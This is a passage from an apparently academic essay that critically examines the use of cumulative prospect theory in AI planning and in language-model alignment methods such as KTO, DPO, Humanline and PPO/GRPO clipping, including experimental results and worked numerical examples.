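The argument also supports loss aversion better than it supports probability weighting. A commuter who is 6 minutes late feels the delay, and may well feel it more than she would enjoy an early arrival. But she never experiences a probability, and over a year the bad days make up 30% of her mornings even if the weighting function treats them as 33%. Anyone who wants the lights to use the probability weights too has to claim that her view of the plan beforehand matters, or that the bad days count for more than their share when she looks back.

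Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, add that a planner can apply human attitudes to risk in problems too large for humans to comprehend. In their small example, someone finds a betting coupon, which she can use for a 95% chance of €20. Or she can add €5 of her own and play a riskier bet, with a 51% chance of ending up €50 ahead, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing the €5. The risky bet has the higher average, €23.30 against €19, but the safe bet has the higher value under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), 11.07 against 10.19. If she finds two coupons, maximising expected reward means playing the risky bet twice, but maximising CPT value means playing each bet once, which she could not have worked out from her preference between single bets.

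Prashanth and colleagues also claim that CPT makes a planner less sensitive to errors in its model. Suppose one stock pays $10,000 with probability 0.001, and another pays $11 for certain. An expected-reward planner buys the second, but would switch if the probability were 0.002. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that CPT allows for such errors by inflating small probabilities, but this just changes which choices the errors affect. With the 1992 medians, a CPT planner values the risky stock at a sure $81 if the probability is 0.001, and at a sure $129 if it is 0.002. If the safe stock paid $100, the same error would change this planner's choice too.

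### Estimating a CPT value and improving it

To estimate the expected reward of a policy, a program can simulate it many times and average the totals. A CPT value takes more work, because the weight of each run depends on how its total ranks among the others. Prashanth and colleagues' program runs the policy n times, sorts the totals from lowest to highest as X₍₁₎ to X₍ₙ₎, and treats each run as 1/n of the probability. It then applies the CPT formula to the sorted list:

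$$\hat{C}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u^{+}(X_{(i)})\Big[w^{+}\big(\tfrac{n-i+1}{n}\big)-w^{+}\big(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\big)\Big]-\sum_{i=1}^{n}u^{-}(X_{(i)})\Big[w^{-}\big(\tfrac{i}{n}\big)-w^{-}\big(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\big)\Big]$$

Here u⁺ is the value of a gain (zero for losses), and u⁻ is the size of the displeasure at a loss (zero for gains). If 100 runs all end in gains, the best run gets a weight of 0.055 instead of 0.01, and a run in the middle gets about 0.005.

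The estimate approaches the true CPT value as n grows, but slowly. If the weighting function's slope has an upper limit, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many runs, as it does for an ordinary average. The 1992 function's slope grows without limit near 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.61, halving the guaranteed error takes almost ten times as many runs.

The program also has to improve the policy. It describes the policy by a list of adjustable numbers θ, and uses a technique called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). In each round it picks a random sign Δᵢ, plus or minus 1, for every number in the list. It moves all the numbers by a small step δ in those directions, simulates the resulting policy and estimates its CPT value. Then it does the same with every sign reversed. The difference gives an estimate of how the CPT value changes with each number:

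$$g_i=\frac{\hat{C}(\theta+\delta\Delta)-\hat{C}(\theta-\delta\Delta)}{2\,\delta\,\Delta_i}$$

The program moves θ a small step in the direction g and starts again. Each round needs only two estimates, however long the list is. Estimates from a finite number of runs are biased, so the program has to increase the number of runs from round to round until the bias disappears. Prashanth and colleagues prove that the process converges, but the final policy may be better only than similar policies.

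They tested the method on a simulated road network with traffic lights. The reference point was the delay on each route under fixed-timing lights, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. They trained one controller on CPT value, one on expected utility (the same value function without the weights) and one on average delay. They trained each for 200 rounds, then tested it in 100 simulations of 1,000 steps. No travellers rated the lights, but the CPT controller achieved the highest CPT value, followed by the expected-utility controller and the average-delay controller. This confirms that the algorithm optimises its intended objective, since only the CPT controller had trained on the measure used in the test.

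### A robot in a crowd

SPSA becomes too noisy when the policy is a deep neural network, because such networks have so many parameters. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, avoided this problem by training in two stages. They first trained a network to maximise expected reward by a standard method. Then they froze everything except the last layer, reset that layer to random values and retrained it with SPSA to maximise CPT value. The frozen layers had already learned to interpret the images the robot received.

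Unlike the argument about commuters, their reason for using CPT is to make robots safer. They note that people pay attention to rare but serious events and judge outcomes in context. They accept, though, that people handle risk imperfectly, so copying human judgement might be only a step towards something better.

Their simulated robot had to travel 10 units to a goal among 10 moving pedestrians who could not see it. It earned 0.1 for each unit of progress and lost 0.02 for each time step. A run ended at the goal, at a collision or when time ran out, and a collision carried no penalty beyond stopping the robot from earning more. The reference point allowed the robot more time the further it got, so that it could not score well by quickly running into someone. For comparison, Markowitz and colleagues retrained the last layer to maximise expected reward and, separately, conditional value-at-risk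 (CVaR) at 25%, the average total reward in the worst quarter of runs. They tested each robot 5,000 times with 10 pedestrians and repeated the tests with 11 to 15, more than the robots had met in training.

| Robot trained on | Pedestrians | Mean total reward | Reward at the worst 1% mark | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 25% | 10 | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| Expected reward | 10 | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
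| CPT value | 10 | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |
| CVaR at 25% | 11–15 | 0.239 | −0.020 | 1.8% |
| Expected reward | 11–15 | 0.358 | −0.066 | 18.8% |
| CPT value | 11–15 | 0.375 | −0.123 | 24.0% |

The CPT robot moved towards the goal a little more slowly than the expected-reward robot, but it reached the goal more often than either of the other two robots. Its worst runs were better than the expected-reward robot's with 10 pedestrians but worse with 11 to 15, which weakens the argument for its safety in unfamiliar conditions.

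The CPT robot had a higher average reward than the robot trained to maximise average reward, even with the 10 pedestrians used in training. The expected-reward robot therefore cannot have learned the best policy for its objective, so some of the difference between the two robots may come from the training rather than the objectives.

A designer who wants a careful robot could also include the danger in the planning problem. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) reports simulations of ordinary expected-reward agents in 495 configurations, all with some catastrophic state. Near the catastrophe, the agents played safe when conditions tended to improve, even though the risky action had the higher average immediate reward, and gambled when conditions tended to get worse. They also behaved as if losses weighed more than gains. The agents did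 not need prospect theory's value function or weighting function to behave this way, because the possibility of ruin already affects what each state is worth. If a planning problem already contains such a state, adding loss aversion may count the same danger twice. However, such agents cannot reproduce the certainty effect.

### Better algorithms, and plans that toss a coin

More recent methods make the two-stage training less necessary. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a direct formula for the slope of the CPT value J. Ordinary policy-gradient methods simulate runs and make the actions in a run more likely in proportion to its total reward R. Lepel and Barakat show that a CPT planner can do the same if it replaces R by an adjusted score φ(R):

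$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(R)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

In this formula π_θ(a_t|h_t) is the probability that the policy takes action a_t after the history h_t. When R is a gain, the score is

$$\phi(R)=\int_0^{u^{+}(R)}w^{+\prime}\big(P(u^{+}(R')>z)\big)\,dz$$

where R′ is the total of another random run under the same policy. The formula cuts the value of the run into thin slices and multiplies each by the slope of the weighting function at the probability of exceeding that level. The slope is steep for probabilities near 0 and 1, so the highest and lowest slices count for more. The number of runs needed for a good estimate of the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of policy parameters, which is much better than perturbation methods achieve. Like Prashanth and colleagues' method, this one can settle on a policy that is only locally best.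 It also assumes that the designer already knows the person's value and weighting functions, from surveys or earlier studies, for instance.

Lepel and Barakat prove that the best policy for CPT value may have to choose at random, even if the value function is a straight line. Take a choice between a sure €100 and a 1% chance of €2,700. With the 1992 median parameters, their CPT values are almost equal, at 57.5 and 57.8. A planner that tosses a fair coin to decide between them has a 0.5% chance of €2,700, a 50% chance of €100 and a 49.5% chance of nothing. The CPT value of this prospect is 61.2, higher than either option. The coin helps because halving a small chance of a large prize reduces its decision weight by only about a third. Under expected utility, the value of the mixture would be the average of the two, so tossing a coin could never help.

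If the coin selects the €100, the planner faces the same two options again. It still values a toss at 61.2, so it prefers to toss again. It can benefit from randomness only if it sticks to the result.

For problems in which the planner knows all the transition probabilities and receives its reward on reaching a final state, Brihaye and colleagues give the first deterministic algorithm that can show how far a policy falls short of the best one. Simulation cannot show this. Each policy produces a prospect, which is a list of final rewards and the probability of reaching each. The algorithm first computes all the prospects that policies can achieve. This is the tractable part, because the achievable probabilities form a solid with flat faces, and linear programming can find its corners. The algorithm then searches the solid for the prospect with the highest CPT value.

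The search is harder because the best point may lie between corners, which corresponds to a policy that randomises, like the coin toss. The algorithm always finds an answer within the margin of error the user sets, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Brihaye and colleagues see no reason to compute the value exactly, since the CPT parameters are themselves only estimates from experiments. They extend the method to long-run average rewards, but it does not cover costs that add up until the planner reaches its goal.

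### Applying the distortion at every step

All these methods apply CPT once, to the total reward of a run, which is why none of them can use a Bellman equation. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, restore the equation by applying CPT at every step. If ρ stands for the CPT value of whatever might happen next, their recursion, written here for rewards instead of costs, is

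$$V(s)=\rho\big(r(s,a)+d\,V(s')\big)$$

This is the usual Bellman equation with ρ in place of the expectation over the next state s′. Ramasubramanian and colleagues give conditions under which each pass of the recursion brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least the discount factor d. Repeated passes then converge to a single answer, so the program can learn one step at a time.

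Applying CPT at each step gives a different objective from applying it to the total reward. Suppose a prize depends on a single draw with a 25% chance of success. The 1992 weighting function gives this chance a weight of 0.29. If the prize instead depends on two successful coin tosses, the chance is still 25%, but a step-by-step planner with a linear value function weights each toss at 0.42, for a combined weight of about 0.18. A planner that applies CPT to the total reward gives both prizes the same weight, because the total has the same distribution in both cases.

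Loss aversion makes the gap much larger. For example, a sure loss of 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, adds up to a discounted loss of 10, and the CPT value of a sure loss of 10 is about −17. The step-by-step recursion with the same value function converges to about −405, even though nothing in the example is random. The recursion applies the loss-averse value function to a loss ten steps away once for each step back to the present, and each application can magnify the loss again.

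In their experiments, Ramasubramanian and colleagues used the 1992 exponents and weights but no loss-aversion coefficient. Agents had to cross a grid with four obstacles, which had entry costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Every other square had a cost of 1, and 10% of moves did not go in the intended direction. Over 100 runs, the better of the two CPT agents entered the lowest-cost obstacle an average of 0.01 times per run, while the agent trained to minimise expected cost entered it 29.82 times. That agent had probably not learned to minimise expected cost, since it kept entering a square with a cost of 10 when squares without obstacles had a cost of 1. The CPT agents also had lower total costs in most runs on this grid. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which objective is better. Ramasubramanian and colleagues say that the CPT agents behaved more like a human in the same position,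 but they did not compare the agents with any humans.

Other researchers use the same technique to imitate people rather than serve them. For example, a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* describes training models of people with different attitudes to risk.

A designer can also apply the distortion to costs that vary by location. Suresh and Martínez (2019), in *Planning under non-rational perception of uncertain spatial costs*, imagine an agent crossing a room during a fire with an ink-stained map. Each point in the room has an uncertain cost, which is higher on average near the flames and varies more under the stain. Their program divides the possible costs at each point into 20 levels and applies a value function and a weighting function to produce a map of perceived risk. It then searches for a path with a low score,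 which is the sum of every increase in perceived risk along the path plus a small penalty for length.

Different parameters give recognisably different paths. Someone highly averse to costs takes a long way round, someone especially averse to uncertainty avoids the stain and passes closer to the fire, and a planner that uses average cost takes a more direct path. But apart from length, the score penalises only increases in risk, so a path through a uniformly dangerous area is penalised for entering it but not for staying there. This suits a fixed obstacle better than smoke, where the harm grows with exposure.

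To test how many attitudes the model can capture, Suresh and Martínez drew four paths with a computer mouse and had the program adjust its parameters to reproduce each one, in 50 trials per path. They measured the error as the area between the drawn path and the planner's. CPT and CVaR did equally well on two of the paths, but on the other two the error with CVaR was about ten times as large as with CPT. The closer fit is unsurprising, because CPT has four parameters here and CVaR has one. The test also didn't use paths chosen by people finding their way through a fire, and they leave studies with users to future work.

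### A plan that the planner abandons

The main technical objection to planning on the cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value of total reward is that the planner can change its plan without learning anything unexpected. A pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky (1979) illustrates this. The first offers a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second cuts both probabilities to a quarter, leaving a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000.

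Suppose the two problems are stages of one game. The player has a 25% chance of getting past the first stage, and only then chooses between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000. A planner that sets its strategy before the game starts compares an overall 25% chance of 3,000 with a 20% chance of 4,000. The table gives CPT values under the 1992 medians, as a fraction of the value of a certain 4,000.

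| When the planner evaluates | Plan to take the 3,000 | Plan to gamble on the 4,000 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 0.226 | 0.261 | gamble |
| After getting past it | 0.776 | 0.607 | take the 3,000 |

The planner's initial plan is to gamble. If it gets past the first stage and evaluates its options again, it switches to the 3,000, even though the original plan accounted for reaching this point and the options there are exactly as predicted. An expected-utility planner that keeps track of past rewards never switches in this way, because getting past the first stage multiplies the scores of both options by four and leaves their order unchanged.

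A planner that multiplies the probabilities together before weighting them is a poor model of people who see the game in stages, which is how an MDP describes it. Its behaviour is therefore hard to defend as faithful to how people choose. Kahneman and Tversky presented the game in two-stage form and made people choose before it began. Most chose the sure 3,000, although the overall chances were the same as in the problem where a majority had preferred the 4,000. They ignored the stage that both options shared and judged the choice from the later point, which Kahneman and Tversky called the isolation effect.

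A system can prevent the reversal by committing to its original plan. It doesn't need to remember its full history to do this, because Lepel and Barakat prove that a policy can do as well as any other if it depends only on the state, the time and the reward so far, as long as it can also randomise. Commitment would also stop a planner from randomising again. The drawback is that a client who reaches the second stage then values the gamble at about 2,270 for certain, yet the system turns down 3,000 to get it. The case for perceived utility was that people should approve of what a system does for them, but she disapproves of this decision when it matters most to her.

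Step-by-step evaluation avoids this. It chooses the 3,000 both before the game and at the second stage, as most people did in the two-stage version. But judged as a whole from the start, that plan is worth only as much as a sure 737, while the plan to gamble is worth 868. The choice also depends on how the designer structures the MDP. If she merges the two stages into one, so that the planner faces a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, the same algorithm picks the 4,000. Programmers often merge or split steps for convenience, which does no harm with an expected-reward planner as long as the available choices and total rewards stay the same.

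The planner can also keep the CPT value of the total as its objective and predict its own later choices. It works backwards from the last decision, takes its choice there as fixed, and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out. In this game it predicts that it will take the 3,000. It never has to abandon a plan, but it may give up part of a possible prize to restrict its later choices. Suppose that, before the first stage, it can sign a binding contract for a 20% chance of 3,400 in place of the game. The contract has a slightly higher CPT value than the 25% chance of 3,000 it otherwise expects, so it signs. The game already offered a 20% chance of 4,000 to any player who could be relied on to gamble at the second stage. The client's possible prize is 600 smaller because her planner would not have carried out that plan.

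## Perceived utility in the training of language models

Traffic lights and robots affect people through delays and collisions, so a designer can see which outcomes a planner based on prospect theory should value. Since 2024, researchers have also applied the theory to the training of language models, where the relevant outcomes are less clear. Developers first train a model to predict text. In a second stage, called alignment, they use feedback on its answers to make it give more of the answers people want. If prospect theory explained why the best alignment methods work, designers would have practical evidence for building human perception into an objective.

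### How KTO turns text into gains and losses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from answers labelled desirable or undesirable. Training changes one copy of the model, π_θ, and leaves another, the reference model π_ref, as it was. For an answer y to a prompt x, the "outcome" is the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two copies:

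$$r(x,y)=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If training has made an answer twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model, its outcome is the log-ratio ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat this log-ratio as a reward because of a known result. Developers usually want a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the reference model. For the model that best balances these two goals, the log-ratio multiplied by a constant equals the true reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

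KTO counts gains and losses from a reference point z₀, the average log-ratio over all the answers the trained model might give. It minimises the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weight λ_y is λ_D for a desirable answer and λ_U for an undesirable one, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 1 and both weights at 1, the answer with an outcome of 3.0 has a value of 0.55 if it is desirable and 0.45 if it is undesirable. Training raises the value by making desirable answers likelier and undesirable ones less likely. Averaging over all possible answers would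 take too long, so the program estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same batch.

KTO keeps only part of the 1992 theory. The power function made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic curve, which is also concave for gains and convex for losses. They split the loss-aversion coefficient into two weights, which depend on an answer's label rather than on whether its outcome is a gain or a loss. Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. They also dropped the probability weighting function, because people never see the full probability distribution of a language model's answers.

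### The comparison with DPO

The main alternative to KTO is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. If a rater prefers y_w to y_l, the loss for the pair is −ln σ(βr(x,y_w) − βr(x,y_l)). Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method based on reinforcement learning, both belong to a family they call human-aware losses. In DPO, the rejected answer supplies the reference point.

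To belong to this family, a method mainly needs a reference point and a value that never falls as the outcome rises. It does not need loss aversion or an S-shaped curve. Two methods are excluded because their losses vary even when the trained and reference models are identical, a technical criterion with no obvious link to psychology. In tests on seven models, the human-aware methods did at least as well as the excluded ones, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

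To compare KTO with DPO on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. When both methods were applied after fine-tuning on good answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without that fine-tuning, and with GPT-4 as the judge, KTO did significantly better than DPO on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and about equally well on the Pythia family. KTO also outperformed DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

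For one of the comparisons, workers at an annotation service judged answers from two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained with KTO and one with DPO, against the dataset's own answers. They made 214 judgments for each version and preferred the KTO model's answer in 72.9% of cases and the DPO model's in 62.1%, a significant difference. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 judged, at 65.2% against 60.0%.

KTO's success does not by itself show that it works because it imitates human perception. Ethayarajh and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the value function and measuring the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

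| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, value concave everywhere, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight-line value | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The reference point and the S-shape both help, as prospect theory would suggest, but loss aversion does not. Counting undesirable answers double lowered the BBH score by 22 points, even though that weight is close to the average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found for people. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, probably because good answers matter more on most benchmarks than avoiding bad ones. They suggest the reverse for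 tasks such as preventing toxic text. Under this advice, the weights depend on the task and not on how loss-averse the model's users are. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) attributes KTO's effect on how models encode preferences to a loss-aversion weight above 1, but this explanation cannot apply to the default settings.

The S-shape can also be explained without psychology. The slope of σ determines how strongly an example changes the model, and it is greatest at the reference point. When β(r − z₀) is 5 or −5, the slope is less than 3% of its maximum. KTO therefore almost ignores answers whose labels strongly contradict the model's current probabilities, and many of those labels may be wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues also give this explanation, and *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) classifies the bell-shaped weighting as robust.

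"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that when raters disagree about two answers, a KTO update favours the majority's choice, whereas the model that minimises DPO's loss can favour the minority's. The proof assumes that desirable and undesirable answers have equal weight. If undesirable answers counted double, an update could move the model away from an answer that 60% of raters preferred.

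### Humanline and the perceived distribution

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, bring back probability weighting to explain why online training tends to produce better models than offline training. In online training, the current model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and the model learns from the scores before writing more. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of answers written elsewhere. Online training takes more computing time, however, and is less stable.

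Suppose people perceive the model's possible answers with CPT weights ω, while the training data follow some other distribution Q. Liu and colleagues prove that using Q to estimate human utility produces an error of at most

$$|u(\omega)-u(Q)|\le\|v\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value that the value function can take, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. Training data should therefore resemble the perceived distribution. Liu and colleagues argue that the current model's own answers resemble it better than those of a weaker or stronger model, because people's perceived probabilities are a distorted version of the current model's. In their view, this helps explain the advantage of online training.

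However, the bound holds for any weights, including undistorted ones. If people perceived probabilities accurately, ω would be the current model's own distribution, and online data would match it exactly. The advantage of online training is therefore at least as consistent with accurate perception as with distorted perception.

### The clipping theorem

Their second argument concerns clipping, a feature of both PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Let ρ be the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) under the current model, divided by its probability under a recent version. Let A measure how much better than average the answer scored. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the original model, both methods maximise the average of

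$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" moves any ρ outside the range to the nearest limit. Once a token in a good answer has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, the objective gives no reason to raise its probability further. PPO's designers introduced clipping to keep training stable.

To connect clipping with perception, Liu and colleagues approximate the CPT weight of a long answer with probability p by p^γ, where γ is the parameter that Tversky and Kahneman estimated at 0.61 for gains. The approximation assumes that answers more extreme than this one have negligible total probability, which can be true if the answer is very good or very bad but not if it is typical. Because p^γ is a product over tokens, a program can imitate the weights by deciding at random whether to reject each token. It rejects a token if ρ < M·B, where M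 is an upper limit on ρ and B is drawn from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution.

Liu and colleagues then define a more general procedure, humanline sampling, which adds a test for tokens whose probability has risen and lets both parameters of each Beta distribution vary. They prove that the clipped part of PPO and GRPO is a special case of this procedure. If both Beta parameters grow without limit in a fixed proportion, B converges to its mean, so random rejection becomes a fixed cut-off. With suitable proportions, the cut-offs are 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

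The theorem places clipping and the imitation of perception in one flexible family, but it does not show that clipping imitates perception. The human weighting curve implies a Beta(γ, 1) distribution with γ no greater than 1, whereas the theorem requires both parameters to become infinite. A γ of 0.61 doesn't imply any particular clipping range, and the same construction could produce almost any range.

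### Two changes to the training objective

Liu and colleagues propose two changes that can turn any objective with a reference model into a "humanline" variant. Humanline syncing replaces the reference model's parameters every k steps with those the trained model had just before its latest update. Humanline clipping limits every token's ρ to a fixed range, usually 0.22 to 4.48, before calculating the loss. GRPO then applies its usual clipping as well.

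They tested the variants on instruction-following with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A reward model scored the training answers, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each variant won, corrected for answer length, with the uncorrected percentage in brackets.

| Objective | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
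|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

On the corrected measure, models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline, and the humanline variants closed this gap using offline data. On the uncorrected measure, the humanline variants closed about 11% of the gap for KTO, 59% for DPO and 89% for GRPO. Offline humanline GRPO took less than a sixth as long as online GRPO.

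The result also depends on the training data. A Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, trained offline with humanline DPO, had a corrected win rate of 67.5% when the training answers came from one smaller model and 56.3% when they came from another. Online DPO reached 66.5%. Its uncorrected win rate was 74.2%, much higher than the 61.4% and 44.5% of the two offline versions. Liu and colleagues found that offline answers work best if the reference model assigns them a fairly high probability at the start of training.

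They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when the model wrote new answers every 64 steps instead of every step, although the total amount of data was the same. With humanline GRPO on the 64-step schedule, the model solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as with fully online training.

### Human perception or stable training?

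These are useful engineering results, but a reader does not experience a log-ratio, because she sees one answer and doesn't know how likely the trained model or the reference model was to write it. CPT describes people who know the odds, so the reason for leaving probability weighting out of KTO also counts against restoring it in Humanline. A rater who misreads an answer has a false belief about the answer itself, which is a different problem. The weights in Humanline also apply to the chance that a model writes a given text, not to the chance that its advice turns out badly, so even accurate weights wouldn't help a planner decide how to treat a client's 1% risk of a large loss.

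Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly value text differently from money. Liu and colleagues assume that the weighting curve has the same shape for text as for money, because measuring perceived probabilities over so many possible texts is infeasible. They accept this limitation because their main aim is to improve training. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, which quotes Ethayarajh, calls the extension of prospect theory to AI outputs "one possible explanation" of the results.

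Liu and colleagues' experiments give little sign that the shape of the human curve matters. Most of the improvement came from syncing, which they justify by a changing reference point rather than by probability weighting. Humanline sampling, which keeps the random cut-offs, did no better than plain clipping. If the human distortion were useful in itself, it should also improve online training, but the corrected win rates there rose by only 0.3 to 1.9 points, and a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues did expect a small gain, because they considered online data already close to the perceived distribution.

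Their results in mathematics are harder to explain, since whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how anyone perceives it. They suggest that perception may still matter because the model expresses its reasoning in language, which is a human abstraction. But language models express everything in language, so this explanation would fit almost any result. The best settings also differed between tasks. Syncing at every step worked for instruction following but made the mathematics training collapse, so they synced every 12 to 24 steps for mathematics. They chose this interval to keep training stable, not because of evidence about how quickly people's expectations change.

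Other researchers explain clipping without reference to perception. When a model learns from answers written by an older version of itself, ρ drifts far from 1 for a few tokens, and those tokens can dominate the update. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this on school mathematics by using each batch of answers for 32 successive updates. Runs with clipping did much better than runs without it. On one of two random seeds, multiplying by unclipped ratios was even worse than ignoring the age of the data. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also found that training on older data collapsed early without clipping.

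*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) suggests a rival explanation for the 64-fold saving. Its experiments show that very old answers still contain useful information, but GRPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 clips so many of their tokens that accuracy stops improving. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learns quickly at first, but training later collapses. The paper attributes the collapse to updates that lower the probability of text the current model is now unlikely to write, and stabilises training by masking parts of the affected answers. Humanline syncing may help for a related reason. It measures ρ against a model at most 24 steps old instead of up to 64, so fewer tokens should fall outside the usual range.

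*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) treats clipping as a drawback because it discards information from the tokens that have drifted furthest. It proposes a way to convert those tokens into ones the current model would produce, which would remove the need for clipping. If clipping instead worked by reproducing a useful human bias, this change should make models worse.

According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh has pointed out that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a combination of online and humanline training. The developers' report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a similar technique, which masks tokens whose ratios are too high or too low. It presents this as a way to keep training stable when the answers come from slightly older versions of the model. The technique's use in GLM-5 is therefore evidence that it is practical, but not that it works by imitating perception. Liu and colleagues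 chose their clipping range because it performed best in training. To test the perceptual explanation, researchers could instead derive a range from measurements of how readers weigh the probabilities of different answers, and see whether it outperforms other ranges.

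## The case for predicting people's distortions without adopting them

A designer can use prospect theory to predict people without building it into a planner's objective. David Poole and Alan Mackworth take this position in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. They call utility theory normative, because it derives from axioms what a rational agent should do, and prospect theory descriptive, because psychologists judge it by how well it matches what people do. In their view, a theory that matches human choices more closely is not necessarily the best one for an artificial agent to act on.

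One of their examples concerns twins, Andy and Bobbie, who have the same tastes and can choose between two jobs. One job comes with a $10,000 raise and the other with an extra day of holiday each month. The twins don't mind which they get, so they toss a coin, and Andy takes the raise. Their employer then offers each of them $500 to swap. Utility theory predicts that they will accept, and prospect theory predicts that they will refuse, because each now sees the swap as giving something up. A staff-scheduling program that assumed they would swap would produce a bad plan. To avoid this, the program has to model the twins' loss aversion, but it doesn't have to give losses extra weight in its own objective.

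The textbook also compares reference points with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the shapes drawn around them. Similarly, a robot helping a carpenter should expect her to misjudge such lines, but should measure them itself with a ruler. However, the analogy works only if the distortions are mistakes. A line has a length whatever anyone sees, and it is less obvious that a gamble has a correct value apart from what the person thinks of it.

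### Two models of a person's choice

Kwon and colleagues tested this approach with robots in their 2020 paper. They describe an autonomous car waiting to turn left while an oncoming driver approaches a yellow light. Suppose the car's penalty is 1 for waiting and 1,000 for a collision, and turning in front of a driver who speeds up always causes a collision. The car should turn only if the chance that the driver speeds up is below 0.1%. It estimates that chance with a model of the driver and leaves its own penalties unchanged.

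Robot designers usually get the probability from the noisily rational model. If R(a) is the expected reward of action a, the person chooses it with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\theta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta R(b)}}$$

where the sum covers all the available actions. The number θ, called the rationality coefficient, is zero for someone who chooses at random and grows as her choices become more reliable. Kwon and colleagues keep this formula in their "risk-aware" model but replace R(a) with the action's CPT value. They also rescale the decision weights to add up to 1, which matters only when an action can bring both gains and losses.

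With suitable parameters, the risk-aware model can make the worse action more likely than the better one, which the noisily rational model cannot do for any value of θ.

### Yellow lights and falling towers

The first test was a survey of 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, and stopping would cost them a smaller fine for being late. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions stated this probability, some described what had happened to the previous 380 cars that accelerated, and some mentioned only that the light might change. People had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

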